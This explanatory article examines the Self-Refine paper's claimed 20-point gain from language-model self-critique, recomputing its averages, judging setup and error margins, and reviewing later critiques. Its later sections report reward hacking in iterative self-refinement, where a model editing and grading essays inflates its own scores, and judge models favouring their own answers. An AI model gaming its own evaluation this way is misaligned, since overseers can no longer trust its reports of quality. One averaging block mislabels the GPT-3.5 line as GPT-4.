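# Does Self-Critique Improve Language-Model Answers? GPT-4 and the 20 Percent Figure

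## How a model criticises and rewrites its own answer

In self-critique, a language model comments on its own answer and then rewrites the answer using those comments. A language model is a program that continues text. The user gives it an instruction, called the prompt, and the model produces a reply one word or part of a word at a time. Self-critique does not retrain the model. The same model runs several times, and the output of each run becomes part of the prompt for the next.

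The argument began in March 2023, when *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported that criticising and rewriting their own answers improved language models' performance on seven tasks by about 20 percentage points on average. (A rise from 50 to 60 percent is 10 percentage points.) Later work disputed that such critique is reliable. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy on reasoning questions tended to fall after self-critique. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found no reliable success from prompted self-critique outside a few tasks that suit it unusually well.

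The original figure came from tests of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives shutdown dates of January 2024 for the GPT-3.5 version used and March 2026 for the first dated version of GPT-4. OpenAI switched off other old GPT-4 versions on 23 October 2026, according to Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026). The company's current flagship is GPT-6.2 Astra, presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The 2023 results are for models of that time, and nobody can now rerun the experiment on the same models through OpenAI's ordinary service.

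### The loop

Call the task x and the model M. The method uses three prompts: one for answering (p_gen), one for criticising (p_fb) and one for revising (p_refine). Madaan and colleagues write the steps like this:

```
y_0     = M(p_gen ‖ x)
fb_t    = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t)
y_(t+1) = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y_0 ‖ fb_0 ‖ ... ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t)
```

The double bar joins pieces of text end to end in a single prompt, and t counts the rounds from zero. In the first line, the model reads the answering prompt and the task and writes the initial answer, y_0. In the second, it reads the task and the current draft and writes feedback on that draft. In the third, it reads the task and all drafts and feedback so far, then writes the next draft. This prompt includes the history so that the model can avoid repeating earlier mistakes, since it has no other record of them. The criticising prompt omits earlier drafts and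 feedback, so a later comment can undo an earlier one.

The loop checks whether to stop after each piece of feedback. It ends after a fixed number of rounds, generally four, or earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a score. Four full rounds require nine runs of the model (one answer, four critiques and four revisions), compared with one in ordinary use.

Individual tasks depart from this scheme. The dialogue experiment allowed three rounds, and the one on code readability ran for five. The published algorithm returns the last draft, but for dialogue and for inventing acronyms Madaan and colleagues returned the draft that had scored highest in the model's own feedback. A later draft can score lower than an earlier one, because a revision can lose in pronunciation or spelling what the previous one had gained. In one acronym run, the four drafts scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out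 of 25. For dialogue, the choice excluded the initial answer, so the user would get a rewritten reply even where the model had rated its first one best.

A small programming example shows one turn of the loop. The task is to compute the sum of the numbers from 1 to N, and the initial answer is a function that goes through the numbers one by one. In outline:

```
start with a total of 0
for each number from 0 to N:
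    add the number to the total
give back the total
```

The feedback is that the code is slow because it uses brute force, and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. The rewrite drops the loop:

```
def sum_faster(n):
    return (n*(n+1))//2
```

Both functions return 5,050 for N = 100. The first uses a hundred or so additions, while the second uses one addition, one multiplication and one division for any N. The initial answer was therefore already correct, and the rewrite made it faster, though the request as shown does not mention speed.

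The example also illustrates the two properties that the method requires of feedback. "Actionable" feedback contains a concrete step that would probably improve the output, here the use of the formula. "Specific" feedback points to the particular words or lines that need to change, here the loop. Madaan and colleagues also tested generic comments, such as a bare request for more efficient code, in place of the detailed ones. With generic comments, ChatGPT's score on rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment fell from 43.2 to 31.2, which is good evidence that detailed comments help with that task. The evidence is weaker for speeding up programs, where the score fell from 27.5 to 26.0 with generic comments and to 24.8 with no feedback. Both drops are within the margin of error of about 3.5 points that they give for the 27.5.

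### What the prompts contain

Most of the prompts are few-shot prompts, which open with a handful of worked examples for the model to imitate on the new case. Each example in the answering prompt contains a task and an answer. The examples in the criticising prompt also contain a comment, and those in the revising prompt contain both a comment and an improved answer. For acronyms, the answering prompt had 15 examples and the other two had three each.

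People wrote most of the comments in these examples. For the mathematics task, Madaan and colleagues picked two problems that another OpenAI model, Codex, had got wrong, and wrote the diagnosis and the correct solution by hand. In one, twenty dozen cups cost $1,200 less than half a dozen plates at $6,000 each, and the task is to find the price of a cup. The faulty solution sets the price of a cup equal to the price of a plate. In their comment, the researchers go through the code block by block, mark the first part as good and the second as wrong, and explain the relation between the two prices. The corrected code computes (6 × 6,000 − 1,200) / 240, or $145 a cup.

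Such examples teach a model how to lay out a critique, what to look for and how readily to find fault. The request for feedback in the cups example begins "There is an error in the code above". The sentiment prompt asks why a review is not yet very positive, or not yet very negative. One of its examples describes a review as already as negative as it can get, but still asks for a more negative one. This may do little harm with reviews, since a stronger one is always possible. But the answer to a sum may already be right, and a prompt that presupposes an error encourages the model to change it.

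The prompt for constrained generation is more neutral. The model must write a sentence using every word on a list, and the feedback covers which words are missing and whether the sentence makes sense. A worked example, meant to teach the model how to check its drafts, uses the words "animal", "catch", "horse", "lasso" and "ride". In the first draft, a horse catches a lasso. The feedback is that "animal" is missing and that horses cannot catch lassos. By the third draft, a cowboy catches the horse and rides it. The feedback then wrongly lists no missing words, because "animal" still does not appear.

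Unlike the other tasks, code readability uses plain instructions as prompts, which tell the model to give one suggestion for making the code more readable and then fix the code. Madaan and colleagues also skipped the answering step and took the starting code from a collection of competition programs. The model is therefore criticising other people's code, which is a weaker test of self-critique than the method's name implies.

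This process requires a fairly capable model. Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, produced reasonable initial answers but could not consistently write feedback in the required format. Even when the experimenters supplied the feedback, the model often repeated its earlier output or made up a conversation.

### Where the feedback comes from

Researchers use "self-correction" for quite different procedures, and much of the later dispute is about what information the model receives between its first answer and its last.

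In *intrinsic self-correction*, a term from Huang and colleagues, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer using only its training and the text already in its context, with no outside signal about whether the answer is correct. This is harder than correcting an answer with outside information, but it is the common case in practice because good outside information is often unavailable.

*External feedback* is information from outside the model. A program can run the model's code and return the error message, a search engine can return a page that contradicts a claim, and a person or a different model can comment on the draft. The model still does the rewriting, but it now has information it lacked the first time. Kamoi and colleagues define self-correction broadly enough to include this, but insist that experiments distinguish it from intrinsic self-correction.

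An *oracle label* is the known correct answer to a test question, used during an experiment to tell the model whether or when to revise. The experimenter usually compares each draft with the answer key and ends the loop as soon as the draft is right. Although the model isn't given the key, this procedure protects correct answers from revision, so accuracy cannot fall, and each further round gives the model another attempt at the questions it got wrong. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guessed blindly without repeating a guess would always find the right answer by the fourth attempt.

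Huang and colleagues object that someone who already has the correct answers has little reason to ask a language model for them, and they treat results that depend on having those answers as showing only what an oracle could achieve. The objection does not apply to every signal about correctness. A programmer who has written tests for a function can use them as external feedback on each draft without knowing in advance what the finished code looks like.

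Self-Refine belongs mainly under intrinsic self-correction, but its maths results are harder to classify. Madaan and colleagues report one set of maths results without oracle labels and another, with higher scores, that uses them. In their appendix on the maths task, they describe using the correct label to decide when the loop moves on, without mentioning that this applies to only one of the two sets. The results without the labels show what the model managed unaided.

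### Why checking might be easier than answering

The method rests on an assumption that Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*: "Recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them." They compare it to the relation between P and NP in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. In one of their test tasks, the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding such a setting can take a long search, but a single unsatisfied clause is enough to show that a proposed setting fails.

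In their main, less clear-cut task, the model summarised some aspect of a text, criticised the summary and revised it. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique is that the setting is a video game, and the revision adds that the game is Minecraft. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. This partly supports the assumption, but they had trained their models on human-written critiques, whereas Self-Refine relies on a few examples in a prompt. They had also chosen their artificial tasks, including the logical formulas, partly because critiques in those tasks are easier to judge than answers. Recognising an error also covers two abilities, telling that an answer is flawed and putting the flaw into words, and a loop that passes written comments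 from one run to the next needs both. Saunders and colleagues saw no clear sign that the gap between the two narrowed as models grew.

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct answer at the start. They argue that a capable model with a well-designed prompt already gives about the best answer it can for that prompt. Feedback from the same model then only adds more text to the prompt. On a reasoning question, that text may add nothing useful, and it may lead the model to change a correct answer.

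The two views differ on whether a model does its best in a single pass. It plausibly does not when it must write a sentence containing thirty given words. The model writes from left to right and cannot go back to insert a word, but with the finished sentence in the prompt it can check which words are missing. The advantage is much less obvious for an arithmetic word problem, because a model that misread the question while solving it may well misread it again while checking. Huang and colleagues allow for this difference by limiting their negative finding to reasoning. They accept that models can judge whether a reply is inappropriate, so self-critique may still help with style or safety.

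An answer can also improve without the model recognising any error. The criticising prompt may state a requirement that the answering prompt left out, as with speed in the summing example, and the second answer then improves because the model now has the full instructions. A second attempt can also beat the first by chance, because Madaan and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.7, which normally leaves some randomness in the choice of each word.

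## What the 20 percent figure averages

The 20 percent figure is the average difference between the scores of a model's initial and final answers, across seven tasks and three models. Madaan and colleagues do not show the calculation, but their main results table contains every number needed for it. The table differs between the preprint and the version published at NeurIPS 2023, a machine-learning conference. Six rows are the same in both, but the measure and scores for constrained generation changed, so that row appears twice here.

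| Task | What the score counts | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversal | Comparisons won | 3.8 → 36.2 (+32.4) | 11.4 → 43.2 (+31.8) | 8.8 → 30.4 (+21.6) |
| Dialogue | Comparisons won | 25.4 → 74.6 (+49.2) | 40.1 → 59.9 (+19.8) | 36.4 → 63.6 (+27.2) |
| Code optimisation | Programs sped up | 27.3 → 36.0 (+8.7) | 23.9 → 27.5 (+3.6) | 14.8 → 23.0 (+8.2) |
| Code readability | Variables with suitable names | 27.4 → 56.2 (+28.8) | 27.7 → 63.1 (+35.4) | 37.4 → 51.3 (+13.9) |
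| Grade-school mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9 → 93.1 (+0.2) | 74.8 → 75.0 (+0.2) | 64.1 → 64.1 (0) |
| Acronyms | Comparisons won | 30.4 → 56.0 (+25.6) | 27.2 → 37.2 (+10.0) | 41.6 → 56.4 (+14.8) |
| Constrained generation (preprint) | Required words used | 15.0 → 45.0 (+30.0) | 44.0 → 67.0 (+23.0) | 28.0 → 37.0 (+9.0) |
| Constrained generation (NeurIPS) | Comparisons won on words and sense | 4.4 → 61.3 (+56.9) | 2.75 → 33.5 (+30.7) | 16.0 → 39.7 (+23.7) |

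All scores are percentages, and the gains in brackets are percentage points. With the preprint's row for constrained generation, the averages are:

```
GPT-4:    (32.4 + 49.2 + 8.7 + 28.8 + 0.2 + 25.6 + 30.0) / 7 = 25.0
ChatGPT:  (31.8 + 19.8 + 3.6 + 35.4 + 0.2 + 10.0 + 23.0) / 7 = 17.7
GPT-4:    (32.4 + 49.2 + 8.7 + 28.8 + 0.2 + 25.6 + 30.0) / 7 = 25.0
All 21 gains:                                                  18.7
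```

The "about 20" figure is an average across all three models. GPT-4 alone gained an average of 25 points. Including the NeurIPS row raises GPT-4's average to 28.8, the other two models' averages to 18.8 and 15.6, and the overall average to 21.1, but the abstract still gives 20.

Only three of the 21 gains in the preprint lie between 17 and 23 points. GPT-4 gained 49.2 points in dialogue, 8.7 in code optimisation and 0.2 in mathematics. Madaan and colleagues give a range of 5 to 40 points in their introduction, but four of the gains are below 5 and GPT-4's gain in dialogue is above 40. No single extreme result produces the average. The median gain is 19.8 points, and GPT-4 would still average 21 points without dialogue.

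The average also gives every task the same weight, although the test sets range from 200 lists of words to 1,319 mathematics problems. Weighting each task by the size of its test set would lower the overall gain from 18.7 to 14.3 points, mainly because mathematics would count for more. Neither weighting is the correct one, because someone who mostly wants help with arithmetic would need a different average from someone who mostly wants better dialogue, and the seven tasks are not a sample of what people ask language models to do.

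### Different measures in one average

The meaning of a percentage point varies by task. For every hundred attempts, it is one more problem solved in mathematics or one more program sped up in code optimisation. The constrained generation score measures how many of the required words the model used. The readability score is GPT-4's estimate of the share of variables whose names suit their purpose. The remaining three tasks use preference rates, again with GPT-4 as the main judge.

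A preference rate is the share of comparisons an answer wins when a judge sees the initial and final answers side by side and picks the better one. In dialogue, each model's two scores come from the same comparisons and add up to exactly 100: 36.4 and 63.6 for GPT-3.5, 40.1 and 59.9 for ChatGPT, and 25.4 and 74.6 for GPT-4. GPT-4's rewritten replies won about three comparisons in four. Its initial replies had no score until the judge compared them with the rewritten ones, so the difference between 25.4 and 74.6 is not a gain over an earlier score.

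If rewriting made no difference to the dialogue replies and the judge had no bias, each side would win about half the time. GPT-4's rewritten replies won 24.6 points more often than that. Subtracting the initial replies' win rate from the rewritten replies' win rate doubles the gain to 49.2 points, because each win for a rewritten reply is also a loss for the initial one. Measuring the dialogue results from 50 percent would lower GPT-4's average over the seven tasks from 25.0 to 21.5 points and the overall average from 18.7 to 16.4. It would not change the finding that the judge usually preferred the rewritten reply.

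In sentiment reversal and acronyms, the win rates of the initial and rewritten outputs add up to less than 100 percent. The judge could also answer that both outputs were good or that neither was, so the remainder is presumably ties. For GPT-4 in sentiment reversal, the rewritten review won 36.2 percent of the comparisons and the initial one won 3.8 percent, which leaves 60 percent without a winner. The gain of 32.4 points is the difference between those two rates, so it doesn't clearly show that the rewritten review won more than nine times as often as it lost, or that most comparisons had no winner.

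Contest scores also make it unsafe to compare one model with another. Madaan and colleagues note that GPT-4 sometimes starts lower than the weaker models and ends higher, and they suggest that self-critique brings out potential in a strong model that a single pass does not. The dialogue scores are not evidence for this. GPT-4's initial replies have the lowest score of the three models, 25.4, only because its own rewritten replies beat them so often. They were never compared with the initial replies of ChatGPT or GPT-3.5, and may well have been better than both. The argument has better support in code readability and in the preprint's constrained generation, where each answer gets its own score. GPT-4 did start behind the other two models in both tasks, but ChatGPT still finished ahead of it.

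The NeurIPS version moved one more task, constrained generation, towards the contest format. A sentence now wins only if it makes sense and uses more of the required words than its rival. GPT-4's score without self-critique fell from 15.0 to 4.4, and its score with self-critique rose from 45.0 to 61.3. The difference grew from 30.0 to 56.9 points, the largest gain in either version of the table.

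### Absolute and relative gains

The abstract describes the 20 percent gain as "absolute", meaning 20 percentage points. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, cite it without that word, as an average gain of 20 percent across tasks. A reader could take this to mean that a score of 50 rose to 60, whereas an absolute gain of 20 would raise it to 70.

A relative gain is the difference in scores divided by the starting score. In code optimisation, GPT-4 gained 8.7 points from a starting score of 27.3, a relative gain of 32 percent. In sentiment reversal, it gained 32.4 points from a starting score of only 3.8, a relative gain of 853 percent. GPT-4's average relative gain over the seven tasks would be about 210 percent, with more than half of that coming from sentiment reversal. Madaan and colleagues reported gains in points, which is the more conservative measure.

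Measuring improvement in points also has a weakness, because a high starting score limits the possible gain. GPT-4 already solved 92.9 percent of the mathematics problems, so it could have gained at most 7.1 points. It gained 0.2, which is about three more correct solutions on 1,319 problems. But this limit does not explain the result in mathematics, because ChatGPT could have gained 25.2 points and gained only 0.2, and GPT-3.5 could have gained 35.9 and gained none. The average excludes a separate mathematics run that used oracle labels.

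A small gain in points can also matter a lot. Programs written by people scored 38.2 percent on the code optimisation measure. GPT-4's score rose from 27.3 to 36.0 percent, which closed about four fifths of the gap.

### The tasks that a program can score

A program can score three of the preprint's seven tasks objectively, by timing code, comparing a number with the answer key, or counting which required words appear in a sentence. On these three tasks, the average gain is 9.2 points over all models and 13.0 for GPT-4. On the other four, where GPT-4 did the scoring, the average gain is 25.9 points over all models and 34.0 for GPT-4.

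The larger gains may still be real. Dialogue has no answer key, and a rewritten reply may be much better than the first. But those gains depend on how far one trusts the judge, unlike a count of missing words. Most of the average gain on mechanically scored tasks comes from constrained generation. Without that task, GPT-4 gained about 4.5 points on average and the three models together 3.5. These are also the mechanical averages for the NeurIPS version, where constrained generation no longer has a purely mechanical score.

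Wan and colleagues tested later models with one round of Self-Refine on five tasks with checkable answers: the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), sorting words, finding a checkmate in one move, and the 2024 and 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Average accuracy fell from 30 to 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, from 73 to 70 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini, and from 69 to 61 percent for DeepSeek-R1, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It rose from 34 to 36 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

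These averages, like the original one, combine very different results. GPT-4o gained 16.3 points in the Game of 24 and lost 7.5 in word sorting. DeepSeek-R1 lost 32.7 points in the Game of 24 and gained 6.7 on the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to two problems. Wan and colleagues were also testing a rival method and deliberately picked problems on which earlier forms of self-correction fail, so their results can't show that the typical gain has turned into a loss. The average depends heavily on who picks the tasks. It was plus 20 on a set of seven tasks, four of them open-ended, and between plus 2 and minus 8 on five puzzles.

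### Margins of error

With a few hundred test items, some difference between two scores will arise by chance. In an appendix, Madaan and colleagues put a confidence interval around each score, using a formula called the Wilson interval. For a share p of n test items, the interval runs between these two values:

```
( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

The number z sets the confidence level. It is 1.96 for 95 percent and 2.58 for 99 percent, and a higher level gives a wider interval.

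GPT-4's gains are significant by these intervals in six of the seven tasks, all except mathematics. ChatGPT's gains are significant in four (sentiment reversal, dialogue, readability and constrained generation) and GPT-3.5's in three (sentiment reversal, dialogue and code optimisation). In total, 13 of the 21 gains are significant. The evidence that self-critique raised the scores is therefore much stronger for GPT-4 than for the two weaker models.

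The appendix labels the intervals as 95 percent in one place and 99 percent in another. The numbers fit 99 percent. ChatGPT sped up 27.5 percent of 1,000 programs after revision, and the margin printed beside that score is about 3.5 points. At 99 percent, the formula gives an interval from 24.0 to 31.3, with the lower end 3.5 points below the score. At 95 percent, the lower end would be 2.7 points below it.

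If a gain passes only when the intervals for the initial and final answers do not overlap at all, the test is strict, because two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little. GPT-3.5's rise from 41.6 to 56.4 in acronyms fails because the intervals overlap by a little over a point. This method also doesn't account for the fact that each initial answer and its final version respond to the same test item. Counting how many items got better and how many got worse would detect smaller gains. The eight gains that fail are therefore unproven, but some of them are probably real. In mathematics, however, the changes of 0 to 0.2 points are negligible whatever the test.

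In dialogue, the rewritten replies won clearly more than 50 percent of the time for all three models. The lower ends of the intervals are about 57 percent for GPT-3.5, 53 for ChatGPT and 68 for GPT-4. Checking against 50 percent makes more sense here than comparing the two scores' intervals, because the scores are two sides of one contest. But confidence intervals only account for chance in which items were included in the test. They would be just as narrow if the judge consistently preferred longer replies, or if a weak initial prompt had made the first answers easy to beat.

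### Gains by round

Madaan and colleagues also give scores after each revision for three of the tasks, averaged over the three models. These are the preprint's figures:

| Task | Initial answer | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Sentiment reversal | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Constrained generation | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

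In code optimisation, the first revision brings 5.0 of the 6.8 points gained, and each of the next two adds 0.9. Constrained generation improves for longer, by 11.3 points, then 6.4, then 3.0. A sentence that lacks a dozen required words after the first draft may still lack a few after the second, which leaves more for later rounds to fix. For someone paying for each run of the model, one revision brings nearly three quarters of the total gain in code optimisation and just over half in constrained generation.

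The three models' average scores in the main table match the table by round for code optimisation (22.0 before revision and 28.8 after) and constrained generation (29.0 and 49.7), but not for sentiment reversal. The initial sentiment reversal scores in the main table are 3.8, 11.4 and 8.8, which average 8.0, while the table by round starts at 33.9. The final scores are almost the same, at 36.6 and 36.8. The average gain from self-critique in this task is therefore 28.6 points in the main table and 2.9 in the table by round. With the smaller gain, the overall average gain for the seven tasks would be 15.1 points instead of 18.7.

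The NeurIPS version keeps this mismatch and adds another. In its round-by-round results, the constrained generation score rises from 12.1 to 46.1, while the scores in its main table average 7.7 before revision and 44.8 after. According to the accompanying text, the score rises from 26.1 to 46.1 over three rounds, but in the round-by-round results 26.1 is the score after the first revision.

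## Who judges the rewritten answers

The reported gains in sentiment reversal, dialogue and acronyms depend on which answers a judge model, usually GPT-4, preferred. For GPT-4's own scores, the same model wrote, criticised, rewrote and judged the answers.

### How a model picks a winner

A judge model receives one prompt containing the task, two outputs labelled A and B, and a request for a verdict. For acronyms, Madaan and colleagues list four criteria: ease of pronunciation, ease of spelling, relation to the title and positive connotation. GPT-4 must write a short explanation, then conclude that A is better, B is better, both are equally good or neither is good. For dialogue, GPT-4 only has to choose the better reply, or answer "both" or "neither". A verdict for one output counts as a win, and any other verdict counts as a tie.

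The published dialogue scores show no ties, although the prompt allows them. A note in the appendix on sentiment reads "When both win, we add winning rate to either", which might explain the missing ties in dialogue. But that rule doesn't fit the sentiment scores, where up to 61 percent of comparisons have no winner.

The paper is also unclear about which model judged the dialogue replies. The main text names GPT-4, but the dialogue appendix names text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 version in the experiment, and describes it comparing replies on ten listed qualities. If the appendix is right, GPT-3.5 judged its own replies, and GPT-4's 49.2-point gain is based on a weaker model's judgments.

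Judge models can also favour whichever output comes first, so researchers often run each comparison twice with the order swapped and then combine the verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) counts a win only if both runs pick the same output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) also counts one win and one tie as a win, so the same verdicts can give a different win rate. Madaan and colleagues mention no swap in their account of the judging.

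### What people preferred

Madaan and colleagues report that GPT-4's preferences matched those of people in 82 percent of cases for sentiment, 71 percent for dialogue and 68 percent for acronyms. They call these figures correlations but give no formula. The 82 percent presumably leaves out ties, because people left only 3.6 percent of the sentiment comparisons without a winner, while GPT-4 left between 45 and 61 percent. If a tie counted as a third verdict, alongside preferring the rewritten or the initial answer, the two could agree on at most about 58 percent of cases.

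The agreement figures are weak evidence that GPT-4 could tell a good rewrite from a bad one. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people in 82 percent of the sentiment comparisons, but a judge that always picked the rewritten review would have agreed with them in 78 percent. The same rule would score 71 percent in dialogue, equal to GPT-4's reported figure, and 79 percent in acronyms, where GPT-4's reported figure is 68. If the acronym figure does include ties, the rule would score only 45 percent there.

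Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of lucky agreement:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Among ChatGPT's sentiment rewrites, GPT-4 chose the rewritten review in 79 percent of the comparisons with a winner. With people choosing it 78 percent of the time, chance would produce agreement of about 66 percent, so the observed agreement of 82 percent gives a kappa of roughly 0.47. Newer judges do about as well on open-ended chat answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them, including leading models of April 2026, and found that 85 percent raw agreement with human experts corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48.

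The direct comparisons by people are better evidence. In the first set, the researchers themselves judged 150 examples per task. For each example, they saw the input, the instruction and two outputs, and picked the output that better followed the instruction without knowing which method had produced which. In a separate evaluation of dialogue, annotators compared replies in 100 conversations. They could see the ten qualities as they judged and could choose "both".

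| Human comparison | Rewritten preferred | Initial preferred | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversal | 75.0% | 21.4% | 3.6% |
| Acronyms | 44.6% | 12.2% | 43.2% |
| Dialogue | 47.6% | 19.7% | 32.8% |
| Dialogue, separate evaluation: GPT-3.5 | 36% | 23% | 41% |
| Dialogue, separate evaluation: ChatGPT | 48% | 18% | 50% |
| Dialogue, separate evaluation: GPT-4 | 54% | 16% | 30% |

The rewritten output leads in every row, by an average of 38 points in the first three. On the same three tasks, the model judge favored GPT-4's rewrites by an average of 36 points and the other two models' rewrites by about 21. The preference is therefore not an artifact of the model judge, whose scores may understate it for the weaker models. In the separate dialogue evaluation, GPT-4's lead of 54 to 16 is far too large to be due to chance, but GPT-3.5's lead of 36 to 23 could be.

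These comparisons also have problems. The ChatGPT row adds up to 116 percent, so at least one of its numbers is wrong. The sentiment shares must come from a number of judgements other than 150, since exactly 75 percent of 150 is 112.5 (140 or 28 would fit). Madaan and colleagues do not name the model that wrote the outputs in the first set. They also list code readability among the tasks that people judged, but report results only for the other three.

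The bigger weakness is that the researchers were judging their own method. Hiding the labels helps, but they describe the rewritten dialogue replies as "generally more elaborate", and someone who had read many of them could often have guessed which reply was the rewrite. The results support the claim that people who knew these tasks well usually preferred the second version to the first, but they are poor evidence of how large the preference would be among ordinary users.

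### More negative, or just more vivid

Madaan and colleagues also measured sentiment reversal with Vader, an off-the-shelf program that classifies the sentiment of a text, and got a very different result. By this measure, GPT-3.5 nearly always reversed the sentiment on its first attempt. When the target was a positive review, Vader classified 100 percent of the reviews as positive both before and after self-critique. When the target was negative, it classified 92 percent as negative before self-critique and 93.6 percent after.

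The preference judge nevertheless preferred GPT-3.5's rewritten reviews in 30.4 percent of the comparisons and the initial ones in 8.8 percent. Much of the difference comes from the judging instructions, which told the judge to choose the review that fitted the target sentiment better and used more exciting language. In the researchers' examples, colourful reviews use extreme phrases, such as a refusal to eat the food even if paid.

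One example of what the loop adds is GPT-4's rewrite of the review "The food was amazing, I loved it!!", which it had to make very negative. GPT-4 first writes that the food was atrocious and that the reviewer absolutely hated it. In its feedback, it accepts that this is already very negative but asks for more. It then writes that the food was abysmal and a nightmare to taste, and that the reviewer regrets every bite.

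That rewrite helps a person who wanted a scathing review, but not one who only wanted the opposite opinion and already had it. The Vader test cannot show which person is more typical because it only recorded whether a review had the intended sentiment, so mild and harsh negative reviews both pass. But it does rule out the possibility that the 21.6-point gain came from GPT-3.5 failing to reverse a fifth of the reviews and then correcting them.

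### When the critic and the judge share a taste

The critic in the loop assessed answers on the same qualities the final judge used. For acronyms, the critic scored five qualities, which included all four of the judge's criteria. For dialogue, the appendix lists the same ten qualities for both. Some overlap is reasonable, because useful feedback has to address what makes an answer good. It becomes a problem if the critic and judge also make the same errors in assessing those qualities. If both rate an answer as more "informative" when it has an extra sentence, whether or not the sentence helps, the loop will add sentences and the judge will give the longer answers higher scores.

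Choosing drafts by the critic's score makes this worse. In the dialogue and acronym tasks, Madaan and colleagues submitted the draft that the critic scored highest, which favours drafts the critic overrates. If three drafts are equally good and the critic's errors follow a normal distribution, its error on the chosen draft will average about 0.85 standard deviations above zero. A final judge with the same errors would also rate that draft above the others, whereas a judge with unrelated errors would, on average, rate all three the same.

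Experiments with other tasks show that this can happen in practice. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured "self-bias" as the average gap between the score a model gives its own output and the output's true score:

```
bias = (1/n) · Σ (model's score for output i − true score of output i)
```

One study put six models, including GPT-4, through up to ten rounds of self-refinement in translation, constrained generation and mathematics. It accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. For translations from Yoruba into English, a graduate student scored 50 outputs per model before the first round and after the tenth, on a scale from −25 to 0. GPT-4's bias toward its own translations rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The human scores did not measurably improve for any of the three.

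In one case, the original sentence described diabetic mice that had recovered, but GPT-4's translation described healthy rats that had fallen ill. Two revisions changed the wording slightly but did not correct the error. GPT-4's score for the translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

Part of the growth in bias comes from the acceptance rule, which selects drafts that the model overrates. Xu and colleagues also tested selection separately by having three open models sample several translations and pick their own favourite. Bias in LLaMA2-7B, a small model from Meta, rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 14.1 with four and 20.9 with thirty-two. Mixtral's bias fell from 12.4 points with one candidate to 10.1 with four, then rose to 18.5 with thirty-two. Self-Refine chose among only a few drafts, so its selection effect may have been small.

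By an automatic measure, the rewritten translations were more fluent and easier to understand, though they were no more accurate. In a dialogue task, where readers care about fluency, the same change could be a real improvement.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a test closer to the open-ended tasks. One model both edited and judged 23 college application essays over five rounds, and 23 paid annotators scored the results by the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the model's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

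Their experiment also gives a reason to worry less about Self-Refine. A second GPT-3.5 judge, with the same rubric but without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores close to the human scores. The gap was also statistically insignificant when the editor and judge received different amounts of the history. In Self-Refine, the critic received only the current draft, the reviser received everything, and the final judge received just two outputs. This resembles the safer conditions in the essay experiment, though the criteria were still shared.

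### Do judges favour their own work?

"Self-preference" usually means that a judge model favours its own answer over another model's. This can't directly explain Self-Refine's results, because the same model wrote both the initial and the rewritten answer. But a model that overrates its own style may also overrate text that it has revised to suit itself. Xu and colleagues found this kind of effect when GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased another system's translations. The quality of the translations fell, and the scores the models gave them became more inflated relative to that quality.

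Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answer may actually be the better one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that strong models favoured their own answers mostly because those answers were right, but that when they were wrong they picked their own answer more often than weaker models did. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control. On questions that a judge had answered wrongly, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge picked the replacement just as often, its choice was probably due to the difficulty of the question and not to a preference for its own work. With this control, only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. For one version of Qwen, a Chinese open model, the measured bias fell from 37.6 to 4.9 percent.

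Most of the models in that study are from 2024 or earlier, and the newer ones have not shed the bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. The measure compares two ranks for the same answer:

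```
rank bias = average rank from the 7 other judges − rank from the answer's own author
```

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it fourth, that model's bias is +1. All eight models had a positive bias, with an average of 1.22 places. Random ranking alone would not produce this pattern, because it would put a model's own answer in the middle on average, and a model with good answers would then look biased against itself.

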